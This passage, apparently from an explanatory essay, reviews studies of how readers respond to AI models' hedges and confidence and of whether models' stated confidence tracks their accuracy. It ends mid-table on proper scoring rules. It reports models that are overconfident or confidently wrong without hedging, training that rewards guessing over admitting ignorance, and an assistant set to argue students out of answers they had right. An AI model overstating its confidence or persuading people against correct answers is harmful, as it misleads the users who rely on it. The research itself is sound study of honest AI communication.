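In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) studied belief rather than action. People read a model's answers and explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be correct, and the researchers compared these judgements with the model's internal confidence. They found a "calibration gap" between the two, which would be 20 points if the model were 70% confident in an answer and readers were 90% confident. They also found a "discrimination gap", meaning that readers' judgements separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. People overestimated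 the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence.

Hedged wording can tell readers how confident the model is, which they may not otherwise know. In this study, the wording followed the model's internal confidence, which distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Hedges could help less, or do some harm, if they appeared on answers that were likely to be right.

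### Hedges on right and wrong answers

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (September 2026) separates the effect of a hedge from the effect of where it appears. In its puzzle, a person, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four blocks and tells an AI Worker which of 24 similar pieces to place. If the Helper asks for the pink spiral piece and there are two, the Worker may well pick the wrong one.

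The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people in the UK and asked them to take the Helper's side. For each move, people rated how likely it was to be right and how confident the Worker sounded. They then chose to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each person saw one of five versions:

- The original message, which was often vague and sometimes only repeated the Helper's words.
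- The original message plus a precise description of the piece the Worker had placed.
- The description plus an expression of doubt on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. The researchers could do this because they knew which moves were wrong.
- The description plus the same expression of doubt, placed wherever the model's own uncertainty was high. The researchers had asked the model separately for a probability for each piece, and hedged when these were spread widely enough.
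- The original message with the Worker's board in view.

| Version | How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Description | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, hedges only on wrong moves | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, model's own hedges | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, board in view | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% |

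With the original message, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. The description alone cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, a significant difference, without making the Worker sound less sure. A specific statement gives readers something to compare with what they already know, and it helped about as much as the hedges added to it.

Hedges on the wrong moves cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, which was only just significant (p = 0.049). The effect was clearer for the moves that carried a hedge, where acceptance fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge (p = 0.014). Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which wasn't significant. People who saw these hedges did about as well as people who could see the board.

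The model's own hedges did much worse:

| Type of move | Accepted with description alone | Accepted with model's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

Of the 42 moves that the model's uncertainty flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong. The hedge seems to have put people off the 13 right moves more than the 29 wrong ones. But none of the differences in acceptance between these two versions is significant (p = 0.22 for wrong moves with hedges and p = 0.09 for all right moves together), and the researchers give the fall from 87% to 49% only as a description. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves was significantly smaller, by 27 points, with the model's own hedges than with the perfectly placed ones.

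A precision of 69% sounds respectable until one notices that the Worker got about 64% of these moves wrong. Hedges scattered at random would have had a precision of about 64%. On the moves in this study, the model's stated probabilities separated right from wrong no better than a coin flip, though they did somewhat better over the full set of games. The experiment therefore compares perfect hedges with nearly random ones, and a useful real system would fall somewhere in between. (How accurate models' hedges are is a separate question, and the answer varies by model and task.)

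The acceptance rates also allow a rough count of good decisions, meaning right moves accepted and wrong moves not accepted. Out of 100 moves, 36 of them right, people would make about 42 good decisions with the original message, 56 with the description, 67 with perfectly placed hedges and 54 with the model's own hedges. According to the paper's summary, a realistic hedge "can do more harm than good". On this count, the model's own hedges lead to two fewer good decisions per 100 than the description without a hedge, a difference that could easily be chance. The harm would be a more serious worry with an AI that was usually right, because misplaced hedges could then put people off more right answers.

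The participants were judging recordings, and nothing depended on their choices. Someone assembling a real puzzle or checking a real drug dose might therefore respond more strongly to hedges, or might get used to them and ignore them.

### What hedges cost when the AI is right

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people in the US to judge factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0% to 100%, read an AI's response, and judge again. The response was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or assertive ("Undoubtedly"), regardless of whether the AI had any reason for doubt.

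Across both kinds of task, people moved 15.6 points towards the AI's position after a neutral response, 13.2 after an assertive one and 10.6 after a hedged one. Hedged responses moved people significantly less than either of the others. Neutral responses also made people more likely to switch sides than hedged ones did, but assertive responses didn't. Words like "undoubtedly" seem to have added nothing to a neutral response, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that readers already take a plain reply as confident.

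The AI was always right about the factual claims, but participants weren't told this. Across all wordings, the share of participants on the correct side rose from 63.3% before they read the response to 80.0% after. Because the AI gave no wrong answers on these claims, hedging could only hinder people from reaching the correct one. The study therefore measures the harm hedging can do, but not how well it protects people from wrong answers.

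The wording had the most effect on people who were already unsure. Someone who asks for the capital of Mauritania is usually unsure of it, so hedges probably affect people who ask questions more than people who are checking what they already believe.

Hedges can also fail to improve decisions when the reader has no better source than the AI. *Referential Uncertainty* describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which confidence scores, as intended, led people to accept an AI's high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones. But people's decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A hedged answer about a country's capital is different, because anyone with a search engine can check it.

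### Showing where the doubt lies

A long answer may be mostly reliable but doubtful in one place, and a single hedge doesn't show the reader where. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared ways of showing an AI's uncertainty. The study gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a bar with one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of when generating them. Everyone could search the web or follow links before answering.

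The shading made people agree with the AI more. The bar and the diagram didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also led people to check less outside the chatbot. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

A warning that leads people to check less defeats its purpose. Perhaps people took the diagram as evidence that somebody had already checked each step. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), one of the eight chatbot users interviewed reasoned the same way about an AI that said it was very confident: "you double-checked, you verified".

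The study by Villavicencio and colleagues does not establish that doubt is best left vague. They had to use a different method to produce the scores for each display, so the quality of the scores may have varied along with the level of detail. They also did not adjust the scores, even when the model was confident and wrong. Reading a heat map over a paragraph also differs from reading one sentence that begins "I think".

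Confidence percentages can also confuse readers. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed variously took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or how much of it came from the source. Several switched between meanings during one interview. So writing "70%" instead of "I think" helps readers only if they know what the percentage measures.

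Warren and colleagues also ran the largest experiment in this area. They showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of the drug five times too high. Some screenshots also signaled high or low confidence, such as with a label, a percentage or a sentence advising the reader to double-check. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence signals and the answers' actual accuracy had similarly small effects on the ratings.

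The effect may be small because each person saw only one answer and had no decision to make. People can't learn from a single screenshot how often a particular chatbot's "low confidence" answers are correct.

### Disliking doubt and disliking doubters

Psychologists who study advice between people use the term "confidence heuristic" for the tendency to take confidence as a sign of competence. The heuristic is sensible when people who know more also sound surer, but it is a bad guide when anyone can sound sure without consequence.

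Gaertig and Simmons (2018) asked whether people object to uncertainty or only to advisers who seem unsure of themselves. In the 11 studies of *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, 4,806 participants received advice before forecasting an uncertain event. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a probability, or who said that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, more participants chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

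If this carries over to chatbots, users should like "It's probably Nouakchott" more than "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott". But "I'm not sure, but…" is also the kind of hedge that protected users best in the study by Kim and colleagues. Whatever makes people notice a hedge more may also make them like it less. Neither team measured both approval and protection, so a developer choosing between the two wordings has to guess how much approval they would lose for a given gain in protection.

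There is also reason to doubt that people's trust in advisers who give odds on future events carries over to questions of fact. An adviser who gives odds on tomorrow's match sounds well informed because nobody can know the result. But Mauritania's capital is a matter of record, so an adviser who gives odds on it admits to not knowing it.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested hedges about settled facts in *REL-A.I.*, a follow-up to their experiment with the opening words of answers. Fifty people played a geography trivia game with two AI agents, and again chose whether to rely on an answer or look it up. They won points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and got none for looking it up. One agent used phrases of high and moderate confidence, and the other used phrases of moderate and low confidence.

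People relied on high-confidence openings 95.2% of the time and on low-confidence ones 9.6% of the time. They relied on moderate ones, such as "I'm pretty sure it's…", about five percentage points more often when they came from the less confident agent. Those were the strongest openings people heard from that agent, while the same words were the weakest they heard from the other. This makes it harder to assign a fixed meaning to "I think", because its force depends on the other phrases the same model tends to use.

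People rated the less confident agent's competence at 2.45 out of 5, against 3.35 for the more confident one, and 39.8% would have used it for another round, against 74%. This is the strongest evidence so far that hedging could drive users away. But the less confident agent never gave an answer with full confidence, so the result reflects something close to blanket hedging. Also, people who turned down an agent would have played alone, not switched to a rival chatbot.

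An AI loses even more goodwill when it declines to answer, at least when people judge each answer separately. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 US adults rate 18 responses to questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. Some people saw only right and wrong answers. Others saw the AI decline to answer two or four of the questions, either without a reason or with one, such as having found conflicting information.

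People were most satisfied with right answers, then with wrong answers, and least with refusals. On a five-point scale, answers of both kinds averaged 1.94 points higher than refusals. People rated the wrong answers 0.82 points less accurate than the right ones, so they weren't simply fooled. They seem to have preferred a dubious answer to none. Explaining refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two, but the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 when there were four wasn't significant.

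Yet people's overall opinion of the AI was about the same whether it refused or not. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the refusing systems 0.41 points lower. They were also worse than others at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a developer that tuned its model to please them would be serving the users it was most likely to mislead. A developer would see a heavy penalty for admitting ignorance in ratings of single answers, the kind that go into preference data, but hardly any in people's opinions of the product as a whole.

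People also rated the AI's remaining answers as no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused. A model that refuses when it doesn't know is, if it does this well, more reliable when it does answer, but people don't seem to have inferred this. It also isn't clear from the puzzle study whether hedging some answers makes people more likely to accept the rest. Acceptance of unhedged wrong moves rose from 56% to 62% with the model's own hedges, but fell from 51% to 37% with perfectly placed hedges.

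Nahar and colleagues didn't include hedged answers. They also didn't tell people during the rating which answers were wrong, so the preference for wrong answers over refusals might disappear once people know.

### When users learn the outcome

In two experiments reported in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one until they learned that the witness had made a mistake. The mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of it, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible. People apparently considered whether a witness's confidence had been a good guide to accuracy.

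The same logic would favour an honest chatbot. If a user asks for the capital of Mauritania and later finds out that it is Nouakchott, "I think it's Nouadhibou" should harm the chatbot's reputation less than "It's Nouadhibou".

Confident errors reduce a user's trust only if the user discovers them. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that confident advisers who turned out to be wrong lost credibility. But when information about advisers' accuracy was missing or cost something to obtain, the confident ones had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in paying to see the record of an adviser who sounded sure, so a confident tone can make them less likely to discover the adviser's errors.

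In the screenshot experiment, Warren and colleagues told people whether the AI's answer was right after they had rated it. Trust, also measured on a five-point scale, rose by 0.45 after right answers and fell by 1.42 after wrong ones. How confident the answer sounded mattered far less. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 when the answer was shown with high confidence and by 0.41 when it was shown with low confidence. The witness experiments would predict a larger fall for confident answers, but the difference is small, and some of it may exist only because confident answers were trusted more to begin with.

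In one experiment from Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 420 psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then went over five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some students got a one-line hint each time instead of a conversation. For the first four questions, the assistant was always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it argued against an answer that the student had got right and was, on average, 95% sure of. Only half of the students were told the correct answer after each question.

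| Students in conversation with the assistant | Persuaded on the fifth question, assistant right until then | Persuaded on the fifth question, assistant wrong every time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Didn't learn them | 38% | 48% |

The difference is significant in the top row but not in the bottom row. Students who never saw the correct answers were about as likely to give up a right answer for an assistant that had misled them four times as for one that had always been right.

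In an earlier experiment without feedback, 128 students rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one, at 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale. But on a final question that they had been unsure about, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded 89% of them, against 90% for the always-right one. A researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that the students were learning, even though they relied on both assistants about equally.

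Trust also started high and fell after errors, instead of starting low and building up. This is evidence against the idea that hedging will gradually win people over, since a chatbot begins with most of the trust it will get. Calibrated hedging could, however, slow the decline.

The 67% in the table is troubling for a different reason: a good record makes the next error more dangerous. These students had good grounds for trusting the assistant, which had been right four times out of four, and two-thirds of them let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. They needed a hedge on the fifth answer, but Jones and colleagues didn't vary hedging, and an assistant told to persuade has little reason to hedge. Conversation was also much more persuasive than the hints (42% against 17%), so a brief "I think" may have little effect when several paragraphs of fluent argument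 follow it.

People can sometimes judge a human adviser without finding out whether the advice was right. Jones and colleagues cite a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) in which participants did this with advisers who estimated the dates of historical events, possibly because the advisers gave ranges, and a very wide range shows that someone doesn't know. A model's hedges could help its users in the same way. In the many settings where users rarely find out the truth, such as history or relationship advice, hedges may be almost the only evidence they get about which answers to doubt. But these users also can't check whether the hedges are any good, so they couldn't tell a model that hedges honestly from one that hedges at random.

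Findings about human advisers may not apply to AI. In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and that a good record helped AI advisers more than human ones.

Evidence suggests that overconfidence does lasting damage. Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) had people bet on whether an AI's answers were right. A few answers with misleading confidence scores lowered both trust and winnings, and recovery was slow. Zhou and colleagues interpret this study and an earlier one of their own as showing that people keep relying badly on a system that began overconfident, even after it becomes calibrated. If so, a developer that ships a confident model now and adds honest hedges later will make those hedges less useful.

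Whether calibrated hedging earns trust in ordinary use is still unknown, because the experiments are too short. The screenshot study took people about six minutes, the refusal study about 17, the puzzle study 24 and the belief study 32. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues had five conversations, which lasted 1.2 minutes on average. None of these researchers gave people calibrated hedges, let them learn the outcomes, and then watched what they did over weeks.

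By a rough calculation, a user who asks three questions a day might need six months to notice that a model's hedged answers are less reliable than its plain ones. Suppose the model is right on 90% of its plain answers and 60% of its hedged ones, and hedges one answer in ten. The user would need to learn the outcomes of about 11 hedged answers and 100 plain ones to see a difference that is unlikely to be luck (two standard errors). If they find out the truth about one answer in five, that takes about 550 questions. The students noticed a bad assistant after four conversations only because it was wrong every time and somebody told them so immediately.

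## Does a model know when it is unsure, and can words convey it?

The six-month estimate assumed that the model is right far less often when it hedges. If it isn't, more experience won't help the user. A model that hedges at random, as the one in the puzzle study nearly did, is wrong just as often when it hedges as when it doesn't, so training it to hedge more would only add noise.

A hedge is useful only if the model's internal confidence is lower when it is wrong, its wording reflects that confidence, and readers infer roughly the right amount of doubt from the wording. Current models fall short on all three, by amounts that vary a lot with the question and the model.

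### How researchers measure internal confidence

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. Researchers can combine the probabilities of the tokens it chose into a score for the whole answer, usually by averaging their logarithms so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. If "Nouakchott" takes two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the score is √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.73. The score mixes doubt about the answer with doubt about the phrasing, because a model that is certain of the city may still split its probability between "It's Nouakchott" and "The capital is Nouakchott".

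Measuring agreement among repeated answers avoids that problem. Researchers ask a model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and see how spread out they are. One common measure, semantic entropy, is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. It is 0 if every answer names Nouakchott, 0.61 if 70% do and the rest name Nouadhibou, and 2.3 if ten attempts produce ten different cities. The method takes five to ten times as much computing as a single answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) states that it works only if right answers form one group and wrong ones scatter.

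Researchers can also train a probe or a second model to predict a model's errors. A probe is a small program that reads the model's internal state, so it needs access that commercial developers rarely give. A second model reads only the question and the answer, so it doesn't need this access. Both must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

AUROC, which *Wrong with Confidence* used to judge hedges, also works for these measures. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

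### Confidence before and after post-training

A calibration curve plots how often a model is right against how confident it was, so perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that large models came close to that line on multiple-choice questions. They also had models judge their own answers, by asking whether an answer was true and reading the probability of the token "True". OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that the base model, which had learned only to predict text, was close to the diagonal, but the model was no longer close after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when they improve accuracy.

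*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) describes the damage as a "collapse" of the model's spread of possible answers. The formula for RLHF's ideal endpoint shows how this could happen. Suppose a base model splits its probability between two answers on a certain kind of question, giving the leading answer 70%, and that answer is right 70% of the time. If the reward model always scores the leading answer one point higher, perhaps because it sounds more familiar, and β is 0.5, training multiplies that answer's odds by exp(2). Its probability rises to about 95%, but it is still right only 70% of the time.

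Base models can be calibrated over the meanings of their answers, as well as over the letters of a multiple-choice test. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found that nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Even the smallest were, so a model can be well calibrated even if it has very little knowledge. Post-training could break this calibration, and so could letting the model reason before answering.

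A model could still be overconfident even if its developer removed the effect of raters' dislike of hedges. Developers also train models on problems that a program marks right or wrong, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* describes this training as known to worsen calibration. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that is 10% sure of an answer scores higher on average by guessing.

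The damage also depends on how confidence is measured. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that RLHF worsened the calibration of token probabilities but improved that of the confidence models stated as numbers. Post-training may therefore make one measure of a model's confidence less reliable without removing the model's ability to report its confidence.

### Reasoning models

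In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to answer questions and give the probability that each answer was right. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easy science questions, much as people are, because their confidence varied less than their accuracy did.

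To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers built a test called LifeEval. A model learns a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which they will die, and states the chance that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true chance. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models said 34% and the truth was under 10%. For 20 years, they said 81% and the truth was 92%. The five reasoning models did far better than the six chat models:

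| On LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Correlation between the two | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Stated confidence was a multiple of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

This is the most encouraging result on stated confidence, but LifeEval tests an unusual skill. The uncertainty is about how long people live, and a model that has learned the life tables can calculate it. A model that is unsure about Mauritania has to detect a gap in its own memory without any such table.

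Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that longer reasoning could raise small models' confidence more than their correctness on trick problems. In models that read images as well as text, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning usually made token probabilities worse calibrated but made agreement among answers better calibrated in all 16 comparisons. Michael and colleagues encountered a likely reason: once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to come next, however weak the argument was. Repeated attempts each begin the argument again, so their answers can still differ.

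### Near chance on hard questions

Agreement between sampled answers also has a weakness. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 700 hard questions in subjects such as chemistry, olympiad maths and obscure facts, sampling ten answers to each. They tried several published methods of turning the samples into a confidence score, and repeated the test on two larger models. The table shows the AUROC for semantic entropy, for a method called SPUQ that also varies the prompt, and for the researchers' own second model, Pinocchio.

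| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Granite 4.1 30B | Devstral 2 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| SPUQ | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Pinocchio | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Sampling 40 answers instead of ten made no difference to semantic entropy. Llama's average token probability did no better, scoring 0.41. Semantic entropy was also near chance for a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.49. On easier short questions, the same procedure scored 0.74 for one trivia set and 0.63 to 0.68 for two others.

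Hayes and colleagues give two explanations. On hard problems, a model often makes the same wrong argument every time, so its answers agree. The software that groups answers by meaning was also built for short sentences and works poorly on several paragraphs. The second explanation is a measurement fault, so the results don't prove that the models had no usable sense of their own doubt. Some of the breakdowns by subject also rest on too little data to be reliable. Llama got only two of 100 obscure factual questions right, and an AUROC that depends on two correct answers can take almost any value. On those questions, semantic entropy scored 0.44 and SPUQ scored 0.83.

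Pinocchio's results show that the models' errors were detectable. The researchers trained it on 32,419 marked answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Its AUROC was 0.86 on new answers from the models in its main test set and averaged 0.81 on 13 models that weren't in its training data. It could have achieved this by recognising hard questions, so the researchers also looked at 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. Within those questions, it ranked right answers above wrong ones 73% of the time. Adding or removing phrases like "I think" changed its AUROC by less than 0.02, so it was detecting something about the answers that their hedges didn't convey.

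The same test set gives a real example of confidence that is calibrated but of little use, like that of the model that was "70% sure" of every capital. The models' stated confidence was off by 30 points on average. When Hayes and colleagues rescaled it using marked examples, the error fell to under one point, but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

### From confidence to words

A model that can tell when it is unsure might still not say so. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

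Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, gave models an easier standard to meet than earlier studies had. A model might say "perhaps" when it is 90% sure, which would mislead most people, but if it did so consistently a reader could learn the code. So they measured what each phrase meant for each model:

1. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from 11 datasets, and told them to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when unsure.
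2. For each sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question. The share that didn't contradict the sentence was the model's internal confidence in it.
3. They averaged that confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase, and treated the absence of any hedge as a phrase too.

GPT-5's phrases for expressing confidence were hard to learn to interpret. Someone who had worked out what they meant on one dataset would misjudge the model's confidence by an average of 11 points on new questions from that dataset and 26 points on questions from another.

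A model's phrases also differed little in confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the phrases' confidence levels ranged across models from 8% of the average, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 29%. If Gemini's phrases averaged 85% confidence, most would fall within about seven points of that. The confidence of individual sentences, however, ranged from almost 0 to almost 100%. Larger models used each phrase more consistently, but their phrases differed less from one another. Telling a model that it had good access to its own uncertainty made its phrases even more alike.

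Most models did rank their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to the next. But much of that came from the gap between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3 32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge. A reader can therefore get something from whether a model hedges, but very little from whether it writes "possibly" or "probably". This is awkward for OpenAI's advice to use "I don't know" and "I think" for different degrees of doubt. (Liu and Cohan measured confidence by agreement, so on hard questions a phrase could match it perfectly and still say little about whether the answer is right.)

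Telling models to hedge when uncertain only slightly improves how well the confidence of their wording separates right answers from wrong ones. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open models in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. On three test sets, the AUROC for this separation rose from 0.51 to 0.57, from 0.50 to 0.52 and from 0.61 to 0.63.

A model's hedging also depends on things unrelated to its confidence. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while assigning them different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Models speaking as a citizen to a monarch almost always expressed uncertainty. Depending on the model and the role, results ranged from hedging in exactly the right places to hedging right answers more often than wrong ones.

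*Consistent but Miscalibrated* tests whether models can put a given probability into words, which doesn't require them to know how unsure they are themselves. The researchers gave nine models 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The models had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. Most models gave the same answer when asked again, but only GPT-5.4 matched phrases to probabilities well. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for using stronger phrases for higher probabilities, while the next best model scored 0.78. On average, GPT-5.4's choices were within eight points of experts' readings. All nine models tended to overstate how likely events were.

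GPT-5.4 did much worse at describing how certain a forecast was. A 70% chance based on thousands of past cases deserves more trust than one based on fifty, but GPT-5.4 called nearly every forecast "somewhat certain" or something similar. It scored 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The low scores depend partly on the scoring method, since a different measure of spread raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57. Stating the key figures in the prompt didn't help any model.

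A strong model can evidently turn a known probability into a suitable phrase. If it still hedges poorly about its own answers, it more likely has no reliable probability to start from, or has learned in training not to report one, than lacks the words to express it.

### What readers take from a hedge

Even a well-chosen phrase means different things to different people, as with the readings of "possible" that ran from 17% to 89%. The meaning also depends on the subject. Ulmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, though the two conditions were equally common. If a model calls two equally likely side effects "possible", readers may therefore think the more serious one is more likely.

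Yeh and colleagues deal with this by giving each hedge a distribution of perceived confidence instead of one number. They had a model write each hedge into 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home". Three other models then rated how confident each sentence sounded, three times each, which gave up to 180 ratings per hedge. They fitted these ratings with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β (unrelated to the β in RLHF). The mean is α / (α + β), and a larger α + β means that readers agree more closely.

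People read "possible" as 42% on average, but their readings vary widely. Two illustrative distributions show why the spread matters. Beta(2.1, 2.9) has a mean of 42% and a standard deviation of 20 points, which suits a word like "possible". Beta(21, 29) has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 7 points, which would suit a phrase that nearly everyone understood alike. A writer who wants to convey 42% should choose the second kind of phrase if one exists. A list of averages alone would not distinguish the two.

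The raters were language models standing in for people. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.85, but the researchers had shown the models examples from the same human study used for the comparison, which may have inflated the correlation.

Numbers avoid the problem of vocabulary. Ulmer and colleagues report that people tend to prefer giving uncertainty in words and receiving it in numbers. But people treat 50 as approximate and 52 as exact, so "72% sure" sounds calculated and implies more precision than most models have about their own memory. Models also pick up habits from the numbers in their training text. In the text that Ulmer and colleagues examined, "100%" was especially common in newspapers, often in quotes from people saying they were certain.

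Stating confidence as a number is best justified when a model can calculate the odds, as reasoning models did on LifeEval. For a half-remembered capital city, "I think" is more honest, because it is no more precise than what the model can report about its own doubt. Michael and colleagues had to discard 54 responses that gave phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of the requested number, though some of these may have been the most accurate reports in the study.

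### Errors that no hedge can flag

Suppose a model has learned from a bad source that the capital of Mauritania is Nouadhibou, and gives that answer in 100 attempts out of 100, with high token probabilities. It has no uncertainty to express, so it would pass any test of whether its wording matches its confidence, but its answer would still mislead the reader.

More hedging is a poor remedy for errors in answers that agree. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 600 show complete agreement and 5% of those are wrong, while 40% of the other 400 are wrong. Hedging the 400 would flag 160 of the 190 errors. To flag the last 30, the model would have to hedge the other 600 as well, which would add 19 needless hedges for each useful one, and readers could no longer tell the two groups apart. Hedging based on agreement would work even less well on the hard questions that Hayes and colleagues used, because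 answers that agreed were about as likely to be wrong as answers that didn't.

A search or a second model can catch some of these errors. Hayes and colleagues found many answers for which a model claimed 100% confidence but Pinocchio estimated less than a 1% chance of being right. All of them were wrong. But Pinocchio also gave 48 wrong answers, 2.5% of its test set, more than a 90% chance of being right, often when a model had described an image plausibly but incorrectly.

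Using a second model this way raises a small honesty problem. If a developer adds "I think" to an answer because Pinocchio flags it as doubtful, the reader gets a useful warning, but the model expresses a doubt it doesn't have. Anthropic's standard forbids conveying less confidence than the model has, so this would count as a fault unless the model first saw the second opinion and became less sure. The developer could instead display the warning separately and say that it came from an automatic check.

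## Training a model to hedge without hedging everything

A separate warning doesn't change the model's own wording. To change that, a developer has to change what training rewards, and the two obvious changes both go wrong. Subtracting a point for every "I think" rewards the model for never writing it, while adding a point rewards the model for writing it every time, even about Paris. InstructGPT's evasive answer about the pumpkin may have been a mild form of this overhedging.

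Both rewards fail because they give a hedge the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong. A hedge should lower the model's reward when the answer is right and raise it when the answer is wrong. The developer has to set the two amounts so that the model gets the most reward on average by reporting its actual confidence.

### Why honesty pays under a proper scoring rule

Suppose the model states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A natural penalty, the distance between the two, encourages exaggeration. A model that is 70% likely to be right about Mauritania's capital receives an average penalty of 0.42 if it says 70%, but only 0.30 if it says 100%.

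Squaring the distance fixes the problem and gives the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The model loses (1 − c)² when it is right and c² when it is wrong. Suppose it is right seven times out of ten. If it says 70% each time, it loses 0.09 when it is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, or 0.21 on average. If it says 100% each time, it loses nothing when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, or 0.30 on average.

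The same holds at any level of confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the average loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, c. The term (c − p)² is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise, so honest reporting gives the lowest possible loss. Overstating confidence by 20 points adds the same loss as understating it by 20 points.

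The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. Here the loss is −ln(c) for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The table shows the average loss of a model that is right 70% of the time:

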